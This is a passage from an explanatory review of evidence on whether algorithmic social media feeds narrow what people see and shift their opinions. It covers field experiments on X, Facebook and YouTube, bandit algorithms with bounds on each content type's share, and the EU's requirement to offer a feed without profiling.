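| Kind of account | Share of chronological feed | Share of algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| News outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Official accounts | 4.8% | 5.1% |
| Other | 4.5% | 4.7% |

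The entropy of these shares is 1.92 bits for the chronological feed and 1.79 for the algorithmic one, or 83% and 77% of the maximum. The algorithm made the mix slightly less even, mainly by replacing news with entertainment. More than half of the algorithmic feed was entertainment, which fits poorly with the theory that X traps people in political bubbles. These shares pool all users, so individual feeds may have narrowed more, or in different directions.

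Both camps can be right about what they measured. Political exposure is more mixed than the strongest claims suggest, and users' own choices explain much of the slant that remains. Researchers who randomized personalization and measured topics for each user found narrowing of 5 to 12% on their respective scales, which is far from a feed with a single type of content. No experiment has followed individual feeds by topic long enough to show where the narrowing stops.

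### Experiments on what people think

A one-sided feed does not necessarily change people's opinions. Meta and academic researchers ran the largest experiments on this question on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. In one experiment, they gave randomly chosen participants a chronological feed for three months. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) reports that the default algorithm had shown people more uncivil posts and more posts from like-minded sources than the chronological feed did, but less political content. Switching the algorithm off reduced engagement with the platforms but had no detectable effect on polarization or political attitudes. In another experiment, the researchers cut the posts that Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third, and this did not change attitudes either.

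Critics later questioned the timing of these experiments because Meta had temporarily changed its usual algorithm around the election to limit misinformation. If the control group's feed was unusually restrained, the difference between the two groups was smaller than it would have been in an ordinary month. The result would still hold for the feeds people had at the time, but it would be weaker evidence about Facebook's normal algorithm. Timing can matter for other reasons too. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) used a model to estimate the effect of a chronological feed, which is usually expected to reduce engagement, and found that it would increase engagement in about a third of the months examined.

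The experiment also can't show what would happen if Meta switched off the algorithm for everyone. It was switched off for only some users, and their friends still found posts through the algorithm and shared them, so these posts also reached the chronological feeds.

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) deliberately narrowed the recommendations on a website they built to resemble YouTube. They ran four experiments with a total of 8,883 people, using real videos about gun control and the minimum wage. In three of the experiments, participants saw a starting video and then chose the next video from four recommendations, four times. In the balanced version, two recommendations came from each side of the issue. In the slanted version, three came from the same side as the video the person had just watched.

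The slanted version changed which videos people watched and how long they stayed, but had no substantial effect on their policy views, their trust in the media or their hostility towards the other party. The fourth experiment compared a sequence of increasingly extreme videos with one that stayed equally extreme, and also found little effect. Only the starting video affected opinions, and only among ideological moderates.

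Exposure was limited, however. Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. The slanted version also changed its recommendations to match when people switched sides, so someone who chose at random would have watched about 2.5 of the four later videos from the starting video's side, compared with two in the balanced version. People with firm preferences would have seen a larger difference, but a session like this still only weakly resembles a feed that stays narrow for months. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects of long exposure or effects on small, susceptible groups.

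In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a language model to find posts on X that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards political opponents. For ten days, they showed 1,256 volunteers more or fewer of these posts in their feeds. This changed how much the volunteers disliked the other party (*affective polarization*), and seeing more of the posts immediately made them sadder and angrier.

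Ranking by engagement tends to favour angry and hostile posts. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* compared Twitter's engagement-based feed with a chronological one. The tweets picked by the algorithm expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24. After reading them, people felt worse about their political opponents by 0.17 standard deviations. This effect doesn't require a narrow feed, since an angry post from the other side can also produce it.

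### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In their 2023 experiment, Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned active X users in the United States to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks between July and September. The final sample had 4,965 people. About three quarters of them had used the algorithmic feed before, and the rest had used the chronological one, so the researchers could separately measure the effects of turning the algorithm on and of turning it off.

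Turning the algorithm on shifted people's views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), enough to move a person from the middle of the distribution to about the 55th percentile. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president. Their party loyalty and affective polarization did not change. Turning the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these attitudes.

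The accounts that people followed help to explain this asymmetry. Among those who started with the chronological feed, 11.7% followed a conservative account after seven weeks with the algorithm, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Posts from these accounts also appeared in their chronological feeds, where the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher than in the control group's. People who turn the algorithm off therefore still see posts from accounts they found through it. An algorithm can thus change a feed by influencing whom the user follows, and a study that attributed all followed accounts to the user would miss this effect.

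Gauthier and colleagues caution that people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from the others in ways the researchers could not measure. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded characteristics did not remove the asymmetry. The effects appeared mainly among Republicans and independents, not Democrats.

### Why null and positive results can both be right

| Experiment | What changed | Length | Effect on opinions |
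|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | algorithm switched off | three months | none detected |
| Facebook, 2020 | a third fewer posts from like-minded sources | around the election | none detected |
| Liu and colleagues | slanted instead of balanced recommendations | 23 minutes on average | none of any size |
| Piccardi and colleagues | more or fewer hostile posts | ten days | changed dislike of the other party |
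| Gauthier and colleagues | algorithm switched on | seven weeks | more conservative on policy and news |
| Gauthier and colleagues | algorithm switched off | seven weeks | none detected |

Liu and colleagues may have found so little because their experiment was too short for opinions to change much. But duration can't explain the whole pattern, because there was an effect on X after ten days and none on Facebook or Instagram after three months.

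Whether an experiment switches the algorithm on or off explains more. The Meta experiment switched it off for people who had used it for years, and Gauthier and colleagues also found no effect when they switched it off. If the algorithm's influence lasts after it is gone, both groups in such an experiment are still influenced, so comparing them can't reveal it. A null result from switching an algorithm off therefore doesn't prove that it never had an effect.

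In these experiments, what people read about politics seems to affect their opinions more than how evenly it is split between left and right. The experiments that changed the balance between political sides found no effect on opinions, while Piccardi and colleagues found one when they changed the hostility of posts. X's algorithm showed people more conservative posts, more activists and far fewer news outlets all at once, so its effect on opinions can't be attributed to a loss of variety.

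The studies also measured different outcomes. Party loyalty and dislike of opponents build up over years, while views on a recent investigation or a war abroad are easier to change. Gauthier and colleagues found effects only on the second kind of opinion, which some of the earlier studies did not measure. Small effects may also go undetected. Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, an earlier version of the YouTube study, warn that practical constraints limit how small an effect academic experiments can detect. A finding of "no detectable effect" therefore does not rule out effects that would matter across millions of users.

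None of these experiments tested whether narrowing a feed by topic changes people, for instance whether readers lose interest in politics after a feed stops showing it. The nearest evidence is an experiment by Haroon and co-workers, described by Liu and colleagues, that tested the opposite change. Nudges led more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users to watch more balanced news, with no detectable effect on their attitudes. Taking news away from people who watch it could still affect them, even if adding news for people who rarely watch it does not.

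## Limits on the sampling distribution and what they cost

If feeds become one-sided because the sampling distribution concentrates, platforms can limit that concentration directly. In 2017, Celis and Vishnoi proposed a method that keeps learning what a reader likes but holds each content type's share between a minimum and a maximum.

### Why the learner settles on a corner

Celis and colleagues set limits of the form

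$$\ell_i \le P_i \le u_i ,$$

where $P_i$ is the total probability of all articles of type $i$, and $\ell_i$ and $u_i$ are the lower and upper bounds. The limits apply in every round and every context, so they also cover the period when the algorithm is still learning.

With two types of content, every possible distribution is a point on a line from all politics to all sport. Limiting each type's share to between 20% and 80% cuts off both ends of the line. Expected reward changes at a constant rate along the line, so the best permitted distribution is at one of the new ends, where the reader's favourite type has an 80% share.

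With three types of content, the possible sampling distributions form a triangle whose corners are the one-type feeds. A minimum of 10% per type leaves a smaller triangle inside it, with corners at 80/10/10, 10/80/10 and 10/10/80. Expected reward forms a tilted plane over this smaller triangle, so it is highest at a corner, or along an edge if two types tie for best. The algorithm therefore still shows as much of the favourite type as the minimum allows, but the feed is now a mix. A reader who clicks on 12% of sport stories, 8% of politics stories and 5% of science stories gets 80% sport, 10% politics and 10% science.

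Upper bounds alone give weaker protection. If no type may exceed 75% and there is no minimum, the same reader gets 75% sport, 25% politics and no science. In one example, Celis and colleagues cap Republican-leaning and Democratic-leaning news at 75% each, and say this guarantees Republicans at least 25% Democratic-leaning articles. That is true only if there are no other types. With a third type for neutral news, the remaining 25% could all be neutral.

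The limits also don't affect which articles are chosen within a type, so if science has a 10% minimum, that 10% goes to whichever science article gets the most clicks. Because the limits apply to the probability of each type and don't guarantee what appears on a given screen, about 35% of ten-story screens still contain no science story when science is sampled at its 10% minimum.

### Two algorithms that stay within the bounds

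*Constrained-ε-Greedy* is a version of epsilon-greedy for bounded distributions. Besides the bounds, it needs a permitted mix $q_f$ to use for exploration. This mix must lie far enough inside the permitted region that any article's share could change by $\eta$ without breaking a bound. The algorithm also needs $d$, the difference in expected reward between the best corner and the second-best, or a lower estimate of it. It then works as follows:

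1. Set every article's estimated reward to zero.
2. In round $t$, set the exploration rate to $\varepsilon_t = \min\{1,\ 4/(\eta d^2 t)\}$.
3. Find $p^t$, the permitted distribution with the highest estimated reward.
4. Draw an article from the mix $(1-\varepsilon_t)\,p^t + \varepsilon_t\, q_f$.
5. Observe whether the reader clicks, and update that article's average reward.

The third step solves a *linear program*, which means it maximizes a weighted sum under linear limits. If no article belongs to two types, the solution first gives each type its minimum probability, all of it on that type's best-looking article. The remaining probability goes to the best-looking article overall until its type reaches its maximum, then to the best-looking article of another type, and so on. The fourth step draws from a weighted average of $p^t$ and $q_f$. Both distributions respect the bounds, so any weighted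 average of them does too.

The exploration rate has to be high when the corners are close in reward. With click rates of 12% and 10% and bounds of 20% and 80%, the two corners have expected click rates of 11.6% and 10.4%, so $d$ is 0.012. If the exploration mix is an even split, $\eta$ is 0.3, and the algorithm only explores for about the first 93,000 rounds. A person who sees 30 stories a day would take more than eight years to get through that many rounds. Celis and colleagues used $\varepsilon_t = \min\{1, 10/t\}$ in their experiments, which explores far less than their theorem requires, so the guarantee doesn't cover those runs.

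Their other algorithm, *L1-OFUL*, is closer to UCB. It estimates every article's reward and keeps a region of plausible values around those estimates. In each round it picks the permitted distribution with the highest expected reward under the most favourable values in that region. The older algorithm OFUL uses an ellipsoid as the region, which makes picking the distribution NP-hard, so no known method solves it quickly in every case. L1-OFUL instead uses a shape with $2k$ corners for $k$ articles and solves one linear program per corner.

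| | Constrained-ε-Greedy | L1-OFUL |
|---|---|---|
| Linear programs per round | 1 | $2k$ |
| Regret grows at most in proportion to | $\dfrac{\log T}{\eta d^2}$ | $\dfrac{k}{d}\left(\log^2 T + k\log T + k^2 \log\log T\right)$ |
| Time for 2,000 rounds with 81 articles | 3.9 seconds | 187.7 seconds |

Regret here means the loss compared with the best permitted distribution, so it leaves out the reward lost to the bounds. L1-OFUL has the better guarantee when the corners are close in reward, because its regret bound contains $1/d$ rather than $1/d^2$. With many articles, the $k^3$ term in that regret bound dominates. In the test with 81 articles, Constrained-ε-Greedy was 48 times faster than L1-OFUL and also obtained more reward under most of the limits tried.

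### What a forced share costs

Suppose the reader's favourite type has a click rate of $\mu$, and a type with a click gap of $\alpha$ must have a share of $\ell$. The expected reward per display is then

$$(1-\ell)\,\mu + \ell\,(\mu-\alpha) = \mu - \ell\alpha .$$

The cost of the rule is $\ell\alpha$, the forced share times the click gap. With several forced types, the costs add up.

In the long run, a bandit algorithm removes a type of content from the feed even if the reader clicks on it only slightly less often than on the favorite type, but the difference in click rates determines how many clicks are lost by bringing it back. If a reader clicks on 12% of politics stories and 10% of sport stories, an all-politics feed gets 120 clicks per 1,000 displays, and giving sport a 20% share loses 4 of them. With rates of 20% and 10%, the same share loses 20 of 200. Adding variety therefore loses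 few clicks for readers with mild preferences, whose one-sided feeds also reflect their tastes least well.

Celis and colleagues' synthetic experiment gave the same result. They simulated two types with four articles each, with average rewards of 0.28, 0.46, 0.64 and 0.82, and subtracted $\alpha$ from the rewards of the less-liked type. Requiring a minimum share of $\ell$ for each type reduced the reward by about $\alpha\ell$, both when $\ell$ varied with $\alpha$ fixed at 0.1 and when $\alpha$ varied with $\ell$ fixed at 0.25. This loss follows from arithmetic once an algorithm has found the best article of each type, so the experiment mainly shows that both algorithms did so within 1,000 rounds.

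It also shows the value of choosing the forced stories well. The best article of the less-liked type earns 0.72, only 0.10 less than the favourite, while a random article of that type earns 0.45 on average, 0.37 less than the favourite. A method that met the bounds by adding randomly chosen articles did much worse than the two algorithms.

When readers share a context, a minimum share for one type of content raises the click rate of some readers and lowers that of others. In the earlier example of 60 sport fans and 40 science fans, the unrestricted feed ends up showing everyone sport. A 20% minimum for science lowers the pool's click rate only from 22% to 21.2%. The sport fans' rate falls from 30% to 26%, and the science fans' rate rises from 10% to 14%.

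The formula assumes that click rates stay fixed. If repetition bores readers, a minimum share may reduce clicks by less than $\ell\alpha$ or even increase them, as alternating between politics and sport did in the satiation model. In Kalimeris and colleagues' Facebook experiment, showing less of one overrepresented kind of video slightly increased interaction. This is consistent with the effect of boredom, although the experiment didn't test minimum shares.

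### Twenty-one news readers and seven categories

For a more realistic test, Celis and colleagues used the YOW dataset, which records what 24 paid users read over four weeks and how they rated it. They kept 21 users and sorted 3,403 articles into seven categories: science, entertainment, business, world, politics, sport and US news. The simulation treated each user as a separate context and had 81 arms, the average number of different articles read per day across all users.

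An article's reward depended on its average rating and on how much of the user's reading came from its category. Celis and colleagues assumed that articles from a category the user had never read would earn nothing, which they call pessimistic. It probably is, because a personalized recommender had suggested the articles in the original study. Someone who read no sport may have been offered few sport stories, so the simulation may treat a gap in the earlier recommendations as a dislike.

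The limits reduced revenue more here than in the synthetic experiment. Under the tightest limits, the two algorithms did little better than picking articles at random within the bounds, because many of the forced displays earned nothing. Under moderate limits, they did clearly better. Celis and colleagues measured the limits by *risk difference*, the largest difference in a type's share between any two users. They report that keeping it below $1-x$ costs roughly $20x$% of revenue for $x$ below one half, apparently on this dataset. At $x = 0.25$, that is 5%, compared with about 1.5% for the same limit in the synthetic experiment.

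Unless the limits were tight, upper bounds reduced reward less than lower bounds for the same risk difference, because they allow a less varied feed. With seven categories, a risk difference of 0.75 allows either a maximum of 75% per category or a minimum of about 3.6%. Under the maximum, the other 25% can all go to the reader's second-favourite category. The minimum requires all seven categories to appear, including any that the simulation assumes are worthless to the reader.

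In their 2019 conference paper, Celis and colleagues apply the same framework to a curated set of liberal and conservative articles. They find that the bounds control how one-sided the feed becomes but sacrifice some revenue. They also test the method on MovieLens film ratings as a general way to select varied content.

None of these experiments tests whether concentration causes the one-sided feeds people report. They use synthetic or stored data, and in the 2018 simulations the unrestricted algorithm concentrates because the researchers gave each user fixed tastes. Even a successful trial on a live platform would not show that concentration was the cause, because a cap on each type's share would also broaden a feed that had narrowed for other reasons, such as the reader's choice of accounts to follow.

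### Limits that depend on what other users see

Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2023) point out two problems with fixed bounds in *Disincentivizing Polarization in Social Networks*. Someone has to decide how much fashion and how much world news everyone needs, and a minimum forces a type of content on users even if nobody wants it. They propose tying each user's feed to what other users see.

In their first attempt, no type's share in a user's feed could differ from the average over all users by more than $\Delta$. Suppose $\Delta$ is 0.3, and 60 of 100 users like only left-leaning news while the other 40 like only right-leaning news. The share of left-leaning news in the two groups' feeds may then differ by at most 50 percentage points, so the platform has to show at least one group news it doesn't like. Making half of the smaller group's feed left-leaning loses 20 clicks per round, while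 making half of the larger group's feed right-leaning loses 30. A platform that maximizes clicks therefore gives the 60 only left-leaning news and the 40 an even mix, so only the minority sees news it doesn't like. Borgs and colleagues call this "tyranny of the majority".

Their revised rule requires each type's share of every user's feed to be at least $\gamma$ times its average share over all users. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the 60 users in the majority now get 80% left-leaning and 20% right-leaning news, and the 40 in the minority get 30% and 70%. Right-leaning news makes up 40% of all displays, so it must make up at least 20% of every user's feed. Each group loses 12 clicks per round. The total loss of 24 is slightly larger than under the first rule, and each member of the minority still loses more than each member of the majority.

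The revised rule limits differences between users, not how one-sided a feed is. If every user preferred politics, the rule would allow the platform to show them only politics. A high $\gamma$ can even produce one-sided feeds. In the example, the mixed arrangement yields $100 - 48\gamma$ clicks per round, while showing everyone only left-leaning news yields 60. Above $\gamma \approx 0.83$, the platform therefore gets the most clicks by dropping right-leaning news. Its average share is then zero, so the rule no longer requires anyone to see it. Borgs and colleagues' guarantee that users mostly see what they like applies only for $\gamma$ up to one half.

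They also consider penalties instead of a strict limit. In one version, an auditor checks the content that users actually saw, so the platform doesn't have to reveal its probabilities. This suits outside regulation better than the original bounds, which require knowing the sampling distribution in every round.

In a test using 58 MovieLens users' ratings of 18 film genres, the rule reduced users' total utility only slightly. However, the test used a user's average rating of a genre as the reward for showing it. People mostly rate films they chose to watch, so someone who dislikes horror but enjoyed two carefully chosen horror films appears to like the genre. This makes the loss of utility from forced variety look small, whereas the zero rewards in the YOW experiment exaggerate it. The true loss for most feeds probably lies in between.

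### Calibration and entropy bonuses

In 2018 Harald Steck proposed *calibrated recommendations*, which reproduce the mix of a user's past interests. If 70% of the films someone watched were romances and 30% were action films, the recommendations should have about the same proportions. No regulator has to choose bounds, and a reader with narrow interests keeps a narrow feed.

The effect of calibration depends on how the platform measures past interests. For the reader with click rates of 12% on sport, 8% on politics and 5% on science, an even feed would produce clicks in the proportions 48/32/20, so a calibrated feed would start with those shares. Because this feed shows more sport, its clicks are 62% sport, 27% politics and 11% science. If the platform keeps recalibrating to the latest clicks, the ratio of sport to politics grows by a factor of 1.5 each time, and after ten calibrations the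 feed is 98% sport. Calibration prevents concentration only if the platform corrects for what it displayed, for example by using click rates instead of click counts.

An *entropy bonus* makes each type's share proportional to $e^{\mu_a/\tau}$. No other mix with the same expected number of clicks has higher entropy. The table compares the rules for the same reader, assuming the algorithm has already learned the click rates.

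| Rule | Sport / politics / science | Clicks per 1,000 displays | Entropy ÷ maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100 / 0 / 0 | 120 | 0 |
| Maximum of 75% per type | 75 / 25 / 0 | 110 | 0.51 |
| Minimum of 10% per type | 80 / 10 / 10 | 109 | 0.58 |
| Entropy bonus with $\tau = 0.027$ | 77 / 17 / 6 | 109 | 0.61 |
| Calibration to click rates | 48 / 32 / 20 | 93 | 0.95 |

The bonus gives slightly more variety than the 10% minimum for the same loss of clicks, but it doesn't guarantee any type of content a useful share. If a reader clicked on 30% of sport stories and 10% of politics stories, the same bonus would make politics less than 0.1% of their feed. A platform could use the bonus to add variety where that loses few clicks, but it needs a minimum if it wants every reader to see some political news.

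Other researchers want algorithms to target people's opinions directly. *Online Minimization of Polarization and Disagreement via Low-Rank Matrix Bandits* (Cinus, Kuroki and colleagues) uses a bandit algorithm to reduce polarization and disagreement in a model of how opinions spread. *Designing Recommender Systems to Depolarize* (Stray, 2021) argues that platforms should monitor measures of polarization and perhaps include them in the ranking objective. The experiments on real users give this approach some support, since changing the balance of political sides in a feed had no detectable effect on opinions.

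### Letting readers adjust the feed

Readers could also correct a feed if they could see what the system had inferred about them. In *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2024) tested this with 102 US users recruited between September and December 2021.

Participants first answered questions about their views on 11 political topics and their interest in them. A simple recommender then showed them one article at a time until they had voted 30 articles up or down, which took about an hour. Half of the participants could also open a page with sliders that showed their inferred stance on each topic and interest in it. Moving a slider immediately changed the ranking. The system took them to this page after every five articles and after three down-votes in a row.

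Each article had a political rating from the website AllSides, between −2 (extreme liberal) and +2 (extreme conservative). The researchers measured *extremeness* as the average distance from zero among the 200 top-ranked articles. With sliders, it fell by 0.20 on average, compared with 0.08 without them. The direction depended on where people started:

| Starting extremeness | Change with sliders | Change without sliders |
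|---|---|---|
| Low | +0.15 | −0.12 |
| Medium or high | about −0.4 | little change |

Some people therefore used the sliders to get more extreme news, although the increase in the low group was not statistically significant on its own.

Political stances became less varied in both groups. Their entropy, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.17 with sliders and 0.16 without. A feed can become less extreme and less varied at once. For example, a feed split evenly between extremely liberal and extremely conservative articles has an extremeness of 2 and an entropy of 0.43, while a feed of only centrist articles scores zero on both. The study did not measure topic variety in the same way, so it can't show whether the sliders increased it.

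These results are tentative. None of the group differences passes the paper's stricter significance threshold for testing four hypotheses per measure, and participants used an experimental website for an hour rather than a real feed for months. The finding about awareness is more useful to designers, because a reader who believes that a feed is already varied has no reason to adjust it. Participants without sliders mostly agreed that they had seen diverse articles, but far fewer agreed after Liu and colleagues showed them a chart of the political stances.

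### Who should set the bounds

In the demonstration by Kapoor and colleagues, liberal articles make up between 20% and 80% of the balanced feed by default, and readers can change both limits with sliders. Kapoor and colleagues warn that asking users for the limits may not always be "feasible or desireable". Readers who want a one-sided feed can set the limits to 0% and 100%, and those who don't know that their feed is one-sided may never open the settings.

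Platforms or governments could choose these limits instead. EPFL's *When our view of the world is distorted by algorithms* suggests that a platform might reserve 10% of a feed for opposing views, and in it Vishnoi warns that the lack of regulation could become dangerous for democracy. A publisher can also have its editors place some stories by hand. Holzleitner and colleagues describe how editors at Aftenposten did this for part of the front page, so the algorithm could not narrow that part.

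Whoever sets the bounds also has to define the types, and the definitions can matter more than the percentages. Kapoor and colleagues classify articles using AllSides bias ratings, which rate news outlets, so a football report from a liberal outlet could count towards the liberal minimum. Celis and Vishnoi acknowledge that news feeds may first need tools to sort their content into types. Borgs and colleagues note that their rule treats content from a hate group like content from any other minority, so if some users see it, everyone has to see a little of it.

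A minimum share of opposing views, such as 20%, could also make readers dislike their opponents more. The algorithm fills that share with the articles that get the most clicks, and these may be the ones that make readers angry. The hostility experiments on X suggest this risk is real, although they did not test minimum shares. A designer could reduce it by filling the share according to quality ratings instead.

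A more basic objection is that forced variety overrides the reader's choice. Someone who always skips sport clearly doesn't want it, and a fixed minimum would waste part of every visit. One reply is that readers click on individual stories and don't choose the mix in their feed. A reader who clicks on 12% of politics stories and 10% of sport stories has not asked for a feed without sport. The feed may also have settled on one type of content by chance, in which case removing the limits would preserve a result the reader didn't choose. A minimum share also works as an exploration floor, so the algorithm keeps getting feedback on the neglected type.

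These replies are convincing for mild preferences but weak for strong ones. Neither chance nor a small gap in click rates explains why a reader has skipped hundreds of sport stories. A default minimum that the reader can lower would restore most of the variety lost to mild preferences without forcing anyone to keep it. This default would not satisfy people who think citizens should see opposing political views whether they want to or not. Their argument is about what a democracy needs, so evidence about what readers prefer can't settle it.

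### The EU's option without profiling

EU law lets users avoid personalization but does not prescribe a mix of content. Article 38 of the Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Article 38 Recommender systems*, requires very large platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to assess or predict things such as a person's interests or behaviour.

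Much of the conflict so far has been about whether people can find the unprofiled feed and keep it switched on. In April 2025, four civil society groups complained that Facebook and Instagram users could not make it their default. The full complaint, published by the German civil rights organization GFF (2025), also calls the option counter-intuitive. Bits of Freedom's *We filed a complaint against Meta* (2025) argues that this makes profiling harder to avoid. The Dutch group then sued Meta and won, both initially and on appeal, according to EU DisinfoLab. In March 2026, EDRi (2026), a European network of digital rights groups, filed a similar complaint against YouTube. Amazon challenged the duty to offer an unprofiled option and asked an EU court to annul it for the Amazon Store (CURIA, 2025).

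It remains unclear how many people use the option and whether it broadens what they see. In the bandit model, removing the profile doesn't prevent concentration, because the algorithm then treats all readers as one context and settles on whichever type gets the most clicks overall. A chronological feed avoids this, but its content depends on the accounts a reader follows. In the 2023 experiment on X, the chronological feed had a more varied mix of account types than the algorithmic one, but for Democrats it was less politically varied.
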